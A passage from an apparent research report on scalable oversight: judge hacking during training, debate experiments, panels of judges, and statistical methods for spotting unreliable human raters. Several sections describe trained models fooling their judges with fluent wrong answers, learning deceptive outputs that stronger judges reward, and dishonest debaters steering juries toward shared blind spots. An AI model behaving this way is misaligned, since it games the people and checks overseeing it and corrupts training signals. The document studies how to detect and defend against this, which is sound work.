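| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
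| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Known answers | not applicable | 61% → 65% |

None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy by more than four points at any stage. The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the solution gets every step right until the final sum, where it writes 31 instead of 41. The largest judge in the table accepted this answer, as a tired person easily could.

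Better judges were fooled less by the end of training. Wang measured a judge's ability as the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. This correlated at −0.69 with the final rise in the judge's false positive rate, as a share of the room it had to rise. The evidence on how quickly judges are fooled is weaker. In one comparison planned in advance, a judge with 6.3 times as many parameters as the model it judged was halfway from its initial false positive rate to 100% after about 26 steps. A more capable judge, with 4.9 times as many parameters as its model, took about 90 steps. If relative size determined how quickly judges were fooled, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second.

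Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, as Wang acknowledges. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, whereas debate is meant for people judging systems more capable than themselves. The one smaller judge solved the problems about as well as the model it judged. The study gives some reason to invest in better judges, but it can't show that a good human judge would remain reliable when judging a much stronger AI system.

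### Noticing judge hacking during training

The usual sign of judge hacking is that the judge's approval rises while accuracy does not. A developer can check for this by regularly testing the system on a reserved set of questions whose known answers are kept out of the reward. Approval alone can't distinguish judge hacking from real improvement, because it rises in both cases.

Suppose a system answers 100 such questions and gets 70 right throughout. At first the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Later it accepts 68 and 24. Approval has gone from 72% to 92% with no gain in accuracy. The DeepMind team summarises changes of this kind with the Matthews correlation coefficient. For a judge who does better than chance, it equals

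$$\sqrt{(a - b)(c - d)}$$

where $a$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $b$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, $c$ is the share of accepted answers that are right, and $d$ is the share of rejected answers that are right. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. In this example the score drops from 0.61 to 0.29.

In a debate, a developer also has to watch for falling approval, because a critic can fool the judge into rejecting correct answers. A steady win rate can hide a problem too, since the generator and the critic may both be getting better at fooling the judge at the same rate. The test needs many questions to detect a slow decline in accuracy. With 200, as in Wang's study, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so such a decline could go unnoticed for some time.

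Developers need an AI or human judge mainly where they have no known answers. They can still test on mathematics while training on open-ended research, for example, but the results may not carry over, as with Buhl and colleagues' trial debates. A critic can point to a definite error in arithmetic, while an argument about whether an experiment supports a theory may depend on emphasis. The system could also learn to persuade only on the questions where persuasion is rewarded.

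In its summary of the work, the DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful AI judge as a substitute for known answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason for caution. A stronger judge rated its models, which were trained on tasks without checkable answers, highly partly because they had learned to write deceptive outputs. These outputs also scored well on a widely used benchmark. Approval from both the trained judge and the stronger one can therefore rise without any improvement in quality.

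Developers could instead have experts with much more time check the answers, as in the discussion of Irving's 2025 proposal. But if the experts could check only 50 answers, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. They might also make some of the same mistakes as the judge.

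## Panels of judges

Any one judge may be wrong, so a natural remedy is to ask several and take the majority verdict. AISI lists this among the open problems of human oversight, along with variations that give more weight to confident judges or let judges discuss the question before they decide. Whether a panel helps depends mostly on whether its members make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

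The mathematical case for panels goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of judges choose between two answers, and each is right with probability $p$. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With seven such judges the majority is right 71% of the time, and with 101 it is right 98% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority approaches certainty as the panel grows, provided each judge is right more than half the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. For example,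 the majority of seven judges who are each right 40% of the time is right only 29% of the time.

Judges are independent if one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Judges who follow the same debate are rarely independent. For example, if the honest debater overlooks the decisive quotation, nobody on the panel sees it.

The theorem also assumes that judges vote for the answer they believe is correct. *When Consensus Acquits* mentions later work by Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) and Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) on when jurors have an incentive to do so. A rater whose bonus depends on matching the majority may instead earn more by guessing what the others will say.

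A simple majority isn't always the best rule. Suppose three judges make independent errors, and one is right 90% of the time while the other two are right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. The best weight for each vote is $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the judge's accuracy. That gives the strong judge 2.2 and the other two 0.4 each, so the strong judge always decides. The developer has to know each judge's accuracy to use these weights, and estimating it without an answer key is a separate problem.

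A developer who fears one kind of error more than the other can also change how many votes the panel needs to accept an answer. The Mishnah, a collection of early rabbinic law, required a majority of one to acquit a defendant but a majority of two to convict. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each of three raters independently accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Under majority rule, 65% of the answers the panel accepts are right. Requiring all three raters to accept an answer raises this to 77%, but the panel then rejects nearly four out of five right answers.

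### When most judges make the same mistake

A panel may not help even if judges' average accuracy is above 50%, because they may be good on some questions and bad on others. In each column of the table, a single judge is right 60% of the time on average, and judges' errors on any given question are independent. In the first column, judges are right 60% of the time on every question. In the second, 30% of questions are misleading, and judges get those right 25% of the time and the others 75%. In the third, 60% of questions are misleading, and judges get those right 40% of the time and the others 90%.

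| Size of panel | No misleading questions | 30% misleading | 60% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% | 60% |
| 7 | 71% | 67% | 57% |
| Very large | 100% | 70% | 40% |

Larger panels have better overall figures in the second column, but they do worse on the misleading questions. A single judge gets 25% of those right, a panel of three gets 16% and a panel of seven gets 7%. If a debater learns to steer every debate towards a misleading question, a larger panel is easier to beat.

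Irving argues in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that when people are systematically wrong about a question, an oversight method has to use a different question. Adding judges doesn't do this, since each judge answers the same question.

### Debates about little-known science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both single judges and panels. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 after exclusions. There were ten questions on each of ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror molecules, lab-grown embryo models and exascale computers.

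Participants first chose which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. They also gave their confidence from 0 to 100.

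Next, each participant read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three rounds and at most 100 words per turn. In the supersonic debate, one side cited Concorde, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. Participants then chose again. A separate group questioned a single consultant instead. Some participants discussed the debate with other people or AI models, but only after recording their own verdicts.

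The table gives accuracy before and after the debate or consultancy. The $p$-values allow for the number of tests the researchers ran.

| Condition | Number | Before | After | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, later discussed with people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, later discussed with AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
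| Majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The main debate group was right 57.6% of the time, and Carro and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 14 points either way, so the benefit could also have largely disappeared.

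### How much debate helped a single judge

The 16-point gain in the main debate group probably overstates the effect. Two other groups, which would later discuss the debate, had done the same thing up to that point and gained 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points with a margin of error of about 5. The main group had the most room to improve because it started at 41.3%.

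All the significant human results compare the same people before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between any two human protocols. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate than with consultancy, but the groups were so small that the margin of error is about 15 points.

The pattern of changed answers is better evidence that debate had an effect that consultancy did not. In the main debate group, 35% of people who began with the wrong answer switched, compared with 11% of those who began with the right one. In consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so people were about equally likely to switch whether they began right or wrong. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did, without raising average accuracy.

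The questions may have favoured the honest debater. In all ten topics, the true general statement is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress on it, and the false one denies this. The honest debater could often name a real aircraft or computer, which the other debater then had to explain away. Lies that add a plausible detail might be harder to expose. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

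### Whether voting improved on one judge

Carro and colleagues formed groups of three after the judging, from people who had read the same debate, and worked out what each group's verdict would have been if its members had voted together. For the confidence-weighted vote, they weighted each vote based on the judge's stated confidence after the debate. If the weights are the confidence scores themselves, a dissenter who is 90% confident outvotes two others at 40% and 45%, but not two who are each at 50%.

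Weighting by confidence gave the highest accuracy of any human protocol, but its lead over an ordinary majority vote was only two groups out of 72, which is too small to show that weighting helps. AISI's agenda also suggests giving less weight to people whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy, which would require a record of each person's earlier answers.

The before-and-after gain of 19 points also makes voting look better than it is. A majority vote tends to move accuracy further from 50%, which lowers the score of a group that starts below 50% and raises the score of one that ends above it. Final accuracy is the better comparison for a developer. Across the three debate groups, single judges were right 58.6% of the time and majority votes 62.5%. That is close to the 63% that the jury theorem predicts for three independent judges of this ability. But with 72 majority votes the margin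 of error is 11 points, so the result is also compatible with no benefit.

Almost all of the apparent benefit came from groups in which most members began with the right general belief. After the debate, their majority vote was right 83% of the time, compared with 70% for individuals with that belief. Groups in which most members began with the wrong belief voted correctly 42% of the time, about the same as individuals with that belief (44%). The comparison is rough because most groups probably contained people of both kinds, but it is consistent with the table of misleading questions. Debate corrected many people with wrong beliefs, but too few for a majority vote to help.

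### Keeping only the confident verdicts

A developer can also discard verdicts from judges who are unsure. When Carro and colleagues did this, accuracy rose from 61.3% for all verdicts to 74.0% for those with confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with confidence of at least 85. The stricter threshold kept only 27.6% of verdicts.

Filtering at 85 therefore requires between three and four judgements for each one kept, about as many as a panel of three uses, and the kept verdicts are more accurate than the panel's. However, the panel answers every question, while the filter drops those people feel unsure about. These are probably harder, and a model trained on the filtered verdicts would learn less about them. A quarter of the most confident verdicts were still wrong, and if many of those mistakes share a cause, they would form a consistent false signal in training.

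Judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more from it than more confident judges did. The difference was in the same direction however the researchers divided the sample, but it was not statistically significant.

### Discussion after the debate

In the discussion condition, two to four people met in an online chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. A researcher acted as a neutral coordinator and encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, as six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71, so discussion seems to have reassured people without giving them better reasons.

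In the mixed condition, each participant exchanged short messages with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite answers. Participants weren't told who or what they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance, and their confidence rose from 71 to 76.

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains, but the experiment doesn't show that people should vote instead of discussing, because it scored voting by group and discussion by individual. Individuals were right 62.2% of the time after a discussion, and majority votes without discussion were right 62.5% of the time. A fairer test would have each group vote before and after its discussion.

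Some research suggests that discussion could help panels of judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues in which one minute of discussion in small groups improved the groups' combined answers. But judges who have all just read the same 600-word debate may have little to tell each other, so discussion might help more if each had read different evidence.

### Panels of AI judges

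The study's experiments with panels of three or seven AI judges are only indirect evidence about people. The researchers told each judge to hold a right or wrong general belief and gave one side a majority of one on every panel.

Judges tended to conform to the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time and majority judges 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Requiring consensus can therefore remove the disagreement that makes a panel useful. Minority judges who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong, but this difference was not statistically significant.

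Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58% to 64%, while panels of seven identical models became slightly less accurate. But the diverse panels combined different models with different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. This is weak evidence about larger human panels, because the researchers had given the majority a wrong belief in half of the cases. In those cases, most of the judges started out wrong whether the panel was split four to three or two to one. Real panels would vary in how many members began with a mistaken belief.

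The AI judges' confidence was also a poor basis for weighting their votes. Judges told to hold a wrong belief were more confident when they gave the wrong answer than when they gave the right one. If people behave similarly on questions where they share a misconception, weighting votes by confidence would give that misconception more influence. Carro and colleagues found that people's confidence predicted their accuracy, but they chose topics on which few people have strong opinions.

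### Juries as a defence against judge hacking

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that juries could make it harder for a dishonest debater to exploit a judge's systematic errors. As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, these could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce the risk because its members don't all make the same errors.

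Diversity among judges matters more against a trained debater than on ordinary questions. The judge in the earlier example is right 90% of the time on nine possible final questions but only 40% of the time on the tenth, to which a liar steers every debate. If three such judges form a jury and each has a different weak spot, at least two of them are each right 90% of the time on any question the liar chooses, so the majority is right at least 88% of the time. If all three have the same weak spot, the majority is right there only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge's 40%.

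Training would presumably push the dishonest debater to look for questions on which the jurors share the same weaknesses. A jury therefore has to be reliable on every question a debater can reach, and Voudouris and colleagues consider this worst-case reliability crucial. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measured only average accuracy, because their debaters argued for fixed statements and never learned what persuades a jury.

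Voudouris and colleagues leave at least four design questions open:

- how to use jurors' confidence when it may not match their accuracy
- what kind of diversity a jury needs
- whether jurors should deliberate
- whether to combine people with AI judges

Carro and colleagues offer first evidence on each, but their evidence on human jurors is limited. They didn't compare diverse human panels with panels of similar people, and combining people with AI models brought no significant gain.

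Choosing people of different ages, countries or politics is the easiest way to make a panel diverse, but they may still make the same mistakes. Judges from ten countries could all believe that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. A more direct method would be to test candidates on questions with known answers and choose judges who fail on different ones. The tests would reveal only some weaknesses, however, and debaters may find others. Judges are also likely to miss different faults if they use different methods, for example if one reads a program and another runs it.

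### What a panel costs

A panel of three judges costs three times as much as a single judge, and how much it improves accuracy depends on how accurate each judge is. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote cuts the error rate from 40% to 35% when each judge is right 60% of the time, and from 15% to 6% when each is right 85% of the time. When single judges are barely better than chance, better evidence or better judges are likely to help more than extra votes.

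A panel of fairly good judges can replace a single better judge, who is harder to find. Michael and colleagues estimated that a judge one standard deviation below average gets 79% of human debates right, while a judge one standard deviation above average gets 90%. Three of the weaker judges would reach 89% by majority vote if their errors were independent. Shared errors would lower that figure, so a developer would have to measure them before relying on a panel instead of a better judge.

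A panel of three costs less if the developer asks two judges first and calls a third only when they disagree, since a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. Independent judges who are each right 85% of the time disagree on about a quarter of questions, so this takes 2.26 judges per question on average instead of three. Panels that discuss their answers can't save money this way, because everyone has to be present at the same time. Carro and colleagues had to adjust participants' pay, partly to get people to turn up promptly for these sessions.

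Paying three raters to judge each preference pair may be a poor use of money. A developer who can collect 3,000 judgements can label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. Shen and colleagues' experiments with swapped labels suggest that a reward model already averages out random mistakes across similar pairs, so the larger set may well train it better. However, only repeated judgements show where raters disagree.

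Panels are more useful when a single verdict matters on its own, as in a safety evaluation. Even then, researchers may decide they can't afford a human panel. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used an AI jury to judge 60 debates because several human experts per debate would have cost too much. The jury was unanimous on only 38.3% of its decisions, a level of disagreement that a single AI judge would not have revealed. The researchers drew their main conclusions from other evidence.

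A human panel may work best when a debate ends in one small check, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis. Each member would have very little to read, and if seven people were each right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right almost 99% of the time. But the debaters choose what the panel checks, and organised voters can join a panel with open recruitment.

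## Finding unreliable raters without an answer key

A developer who knows how accurate each rater is can give more weight to the best raters' labels and stop hiring the worst. Raters are mostly needed where no complete answer key exists, so developers test raters on the few questions whose answers they already know, or compare each rater's labels with other raters' labels and with that rater's own earlier ones.

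### Gold questions and other simple checks

A gold question is one with a known answer, which the developer mixes in with the ordinary questions. A good example is whether a fair coin is "due" to land tails after a run of heads. Gold questions catch careless raters and raters who don't know enough for the job. They can also catch a mistake that every rater makes, but only if the developer knows it is a mistake and has written a question about it. They can't test judgement on questions that nobody can answer yet, and a rater who recognises a gold question can take special care over it.

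An attention check tests only whether a rater is reading. For example, a line in the text might tell the rater to choose the left-hand answer regardless of what it says. Someone who clicks at random has a 50% chance of passing one such check and about a 6% chance of passing four in a row, but a rater who reads every word and misunderstands most of it passes them all.

A minimum reading time can also help identify unreliable raters. Two 300-word answers take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a rater who chooses after ten seconds has probably not read them. This check misses raters who leave the page open while doing something else. Slow, careful raters can also be wrong. In Wen and colleagues' study, students spent slightly longer on the misleading programs and still made more errors.

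It takes many gold questions to tell a rater who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. The table shows how often the better rater would miss the pass mark and the worse one would reach it.

| Gold questions | Pass mark | 60% rater passes | 80% rater fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 38% | 12% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 50 | 36 | 5% | 6% |

If gold questions make up 5% of the work, a rater has to judge 1,000 items to answer 50 of them. Shi and colleagues' crowdworkers judged about 86 items each. A developer who updates the score after every gold question and stops once the result is clear needs only roughly 30 gold questions on average for the same error rates.

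Even 100 gold questions leave some doubt about a rater's accuracy. For a rater who gets 80 of them right, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 72% to 88%. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives roughly 74% to 86%, which is slightly too narrow.

### Checking raters against an expert or against themselves

Many preference questions have no right answer, so a developer may ask an expert to label some of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how little this reveals when people's preferences differ. In their model, a rater takes care over a share $\eta$ of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. The chance of agreeing with the expert on a pair is

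$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first answer and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert prefers it. If both are 0.7, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin for every pair agrees 50% of the time. Telling these two apart with 5% error either way takes about 420 checked pairs. If both are 0.95, the careful rater agrees 90.5% of the time, and about ten pairs are enough.

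Liu and colleagues also calculated how many labels an expert would have to check to tell an always careful rater from one who is careful 80% or 90% of the time. They used four public data sets, and in some of them used reward models' predictions in place of people's preferences. Three of the data sets required between 100 and 500 labels per rater. The fourth, in which most pairs have a clear winner, required far fewer. A company that can afford to have experts check several hundred labels from every rater each week could have the experts do the labelling instead.

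They propose showing each rater some pairs twice instead. The chance that the two labels match is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\,(1 - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that a careful rater ends up guessing the second time. This doesn't depend on how many other people share the rater's taste, so repeats work better than an expert's labels when opinion is divided, provided that $\delta$ is small.

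Telling careful raters from less careful ones takes far more repeated pairs if $\delta$ is not small. With $\delta = 0.02$, the value in their main simulations, an always careful rater repeats 99% of choices and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 89%, so about 60 repeated pairs would tell them apart. The ten participants in the study of chatbot memory repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If an always careful rater also repeats 68%, the less careful one repeats 64%, and telling them apart would take about 1,900 repeated pairs.

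The model also assumes that careless raters choose at random. Many probably follow a shortcut instead, such as always picking the longer answer, which produces perfectly consistent labels. If the developer swaps the two answers the second time, a rater who always clicks on the left will contradict themselves, but the swap won't catch one who always picks the longer answer.

A developer can also tie pay to the repeats, either with a bonus for raters who make the same choice on, for example, at least 45 of 50 repeats, or with pay proportional to the share of choices repeated. Liu and colleagues compare each scheme with an ideal one in which the developer can see exactly how careful each rater is. With $n$ repeats, the developer's loss relative to the ideal shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for the bonus and like $1/n$ for proportional pay. Going from 100 to 400 repeats therefore cuts the loss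 to about 44% of its previous size with the bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. The loss arises because raters dislike risk. A careful rater can miss a bonus through bad luck, so the developer has to offer more money to make the job attractive.

These results come from theory and simulations rather than a trial with paid raters. In the model, a rater chooses only how much care to take. A real rater who earns money for consistency could also keep notes or adopt a rule that is easy to repeat.

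### Estimating accuracy from the labels alone

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They had in mind several doctors who record the same patient's history and sometimes contradict each other. The difficulty is circular, because finding the accurate doctors requires the right answers, and finding the right answers requires knowing which doctors are accurate. Their method starts with a guess and then alternates between the two:

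1. Take the majority's choice as the provisional answer to each question.
2. Estimate each person's accuracy from how often they match the provisional answers.
3. Use these accuracies to work out how likely each answer is to be right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the new probabilities in place of the provisional answers, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters, Ana, Ben and Cara, each label ten preference pairs. To simplify the arithmetic, assume each rater has a single accuracy and either answer is equally likely to be right before any labels are seen.

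| Number of pairs | In the majority | Dissenter | Chance that the majority is right, after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ana, Ben and Cara | none | 98% |
| 3 | Ana and Ben | Cara | 90% |
| 3 | Ana and Cara | Ben | 90% |
| 1 | Ben and Cara | Ana | 38% |

Ana is in the majority on nine pairs out of ten, and Ben and Cara on seven each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 90%, 70% and 70%. On the last pair, Ana disagrees with Ben and Cara. If Ana is right, the chance of seeing these three votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.081. If Ben and Cara are right, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.049. The chance that Ana is right is therefore 0.081/(0.081 + 0.049), or 62%, so the method selects her answer instead of the majority's.

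The next step is to re-estimate each rater's accuracy from the probabilities in the table. Ana is now right on an expected 3 × 0.98 + 6 × 0.90 + 0.62 pairs, or 8.96 out of ten, so her accuracy stays at about 90%. For Ben, the sum is 3 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.10 + 0.38, or 6.32, so his accuracy drops to 63%, as does Cara's.

In effect, each rater's vote has the weight $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the rater is right, as in the best voting rule for a panel. One 90% rater, with a weight of 2.20, outweighs five 60% raters, whose weights add up to 2.03, but not six. A rater who is right half the time has zero weight, and one who is right less often has a negative weight, so their vote for one answer counts in favour of the other.

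Ten pairs are far too few for this method. If the rounds continue, Ana's estimated accuracy gradually rises to 100% and the method ends up copying her labels, though ten pairs can't justify that much trust. Passonneau and Carpenter make such estimates more stable by adding a small fraction of an imaginary label to each count.

Dawid and Skene's full model estimates each rater's error rate separately for each possible right answer. This matters when a rater favours one option. If the left-hand answer is better in 90% of pairs, a rater who chooses it 90% of the time, regardless of which answer is better, will be right 82% of the time. The full model gives that rater's labels no influence, because the rater is just as likely to choose the left-hand answer when it is worse as when it is better.

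In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters label an item category 1, and a third labels it category 2. The first two mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1, while the third mislabels only 10% of category 1 items as category 2. Under the model, the majority's label has an 11% chance of being right, and it would have only a 34% chance even if the categories were equally common.

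The method can work without an answer key because three raters' rates of agreement contain information about their accuracy. Suppose that, over thousands of pairs, Ana agrees with Ben 66% of the time and with Cara 66% of the time, while Ben and Cara agree with each other 58% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three are better than chance, Ana's accuracy $p$ satisfies

$$2p - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2 \times 0.66 - 1)(2 \times 0.66 - 1)}{2 \times 0.58 - 1}} = 0.8$$

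so she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for Ben and for Cara. With only two raters there would be a single rate of agreement and no way to tell which of them was better. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that, when the model's assumptions hold, its error rate can become exponentially small. It also discusses cases in which a simple majority vote does better.

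### Results on preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a version of this method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the data sets Zhang and colleagues used to study disagreement. They reduced every label to "first answer better", "second answer better" or "tie", and estimated, for each possible true preference, how often each rater gives each label. They then trained models on the inferred preferences, dropping inferred ties and giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. With their scaling coefficient set to 1 and equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two split gets 0.51.

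The estimated reliability of MultiPref's 227 raters averaged 0.65, compared with 0.33 for random guessing among three labels. Some raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very few pairs. A company that dismissed its lowest-scoring raters could therefore lose people who had just started.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first label on every pair as one person's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. They found systematic differences between these positions. But each position may contain labels from many people, so the scores provide little information about any individual rater.

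They tested direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related training methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives win rates against an older GPT-4 model, adjusted for answer length, without and with the reliability method.

| Data and model | DPO | SimPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | 35.6% → 38.3% | 60.5% → 63.3% | 42.0% → 42.9% |
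| MultiPref, Qwen | 50.8% → 52.0% | 73.1% → 80.1% | 54.6% → 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 28.8% → 31.8% | 28.6% → 40.3% | 38.7% → 38.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | 44.3% → 46.4% | 31.0% → 38.5% | 47.6% → 48.2% |

All twelve figures rose. Including two other measures, 32 out of 36 rose, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. The largest gain in the table was for Llama on HelpSteer2, where ordinary SimPO training had lowered its win rate from 30.3% before any training on preferences to 28.6%. An AI model judged all these comparisons, so the gains are only indirect evidence that people would prefer the new answers.

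It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from knowing which raters were reliable. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties, compared with 12% of each under simple voting. It therefore discarded many more contested pairs, which a developer could also do by looking at how the votes split. When Huang and colleagues went back to simple voting but kept the extra weight for agreement, Llama's DPO result on MultiPref fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, but that version still used most of the contested pairs. A better test would discard as many pairs using only the raw votes.

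### Ordinary users as raters

None of the simple checks suits the labels that chatbot users give when they choose between two replies. The company can't plant gold questions among the users' own requests or ask people to repeat their choices. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest taking the two replies from models of different quality. An attentive user will pick the stronger model's reply more often, while a careless one will pick each about half the time. They write the chance of choosing the stronger model as

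$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness and $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would choose that model. For one pair of models, $\mu$ was 0.74. A fully attentive user would then choose the stronger model in about 37 out of 50 comparisons, and one who clicks at random in about 25.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the careless ones were random. Cai and Li estimated each user's attentiveness with a procedure similar to Dawid and Skene's, dropped the 20% with the lowest estimates and trained a Qwen model on the remaining labels. Dropping these users raised the model's win rate against its untrained version in all four set-ups, from 63% to 67%, from 58% to 64%, from 67% to 73% and from 67% to 68%.

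The benefit of filtering depended on the gap between the models. At $\mu = 0.74$, filtering raised the win rate from 60% to 64%, compared with 67% when the researchers filtered by the users' true attentiveness. When both replies came from the same model, $\mu$ was 0.5 and filtering did not help.

A company also needs to know $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time would be fully attentive if $\mu$ is 0.6, but careless on four out of five comparisons if $\mu$ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to estimate $\mu$. With 50 examples, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. If $\mu$ is 0.74 and the company estimates it at 0.86, fully attentive users will seem attentive only two-thirds of the time.

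Real users could also differ from the simulated ones in ways that lead the method to misclassify them. Someone who likes short replies may keep choosing the weaker model's because they are shorter, and the method would classify that person as careless. It would classify a user who always picks the longer reply as attentive if the stronger model writes more. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, and suggest grouping similar users where it isn't.

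### Confidence as a screening signal

Asking raters how sure they are takes little effort, and the answers sometimes help. MultiPref's raters had stated their confidence, so Huang and colleagues also tried dropping the least confident labels. This raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate after DPO from 35.6% to 36.1% and its result on a set of harder questions from 43.7% to 45.2%, but slightly lowered its win rate without the length adjustment. Huang and colleagues' own method did better on all three measures.

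Stated confidence separates good labels from bad only if raters are more confident when they are right. A confidence threshold would keep every label from a rater who always reports the maximum, and it might discard labels from a cautious expert. A developer could compare each rater's confidence with their results on gold questions, but that takes even more gold questions than measuring accuracy alone.

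Carro and colleagues tested judges on topics about which few people have strong opinions, and the judges' confidence predicted their accuracy. A popular misconception can reverse that relationship. The data science podcast Data Skeptic describes work by Drazen Prelec and Sebastian Seung on questions where the most popular answer is wrong and the people who give it are typically very confident. Weighting votes by confidence makes the result worse on such questions.

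### Paying raters to report honestly

The methods so far mostly look for bad labels after raters have produced them. Economists and computer scientists have also designed payment schemes that reward honest answers when nobody can check them. In peer prediction, a rater's pay depends on how their report compares with another rater's.

The simplest version would pay both raters a dollar whenever their answers match. Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time when they answer honestly, and their errors are independent. Their honest answers match on 68% of pairs, so they earn an average of 68 cents per pair. If they instead agree to always click on the left answer, which is better only half the time, they earn a dollar per pair.

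*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes a payment rule that removes this temptation. It rewards two people for agreeing on the same task and penalises them for agreeing across different tasks, such as when one rater's label on pair 1 matches the other's on pair 2. The table applies the rule to the same two raters.

| What both raters do | Match on the same pair | Match on different pairs | Pay per pair |
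|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 50% | $0.18 |
| Always click on the left | 100% | 100% | $0.00 |
| Report the opposite of what they think | 68% | 50% | $0.18 |
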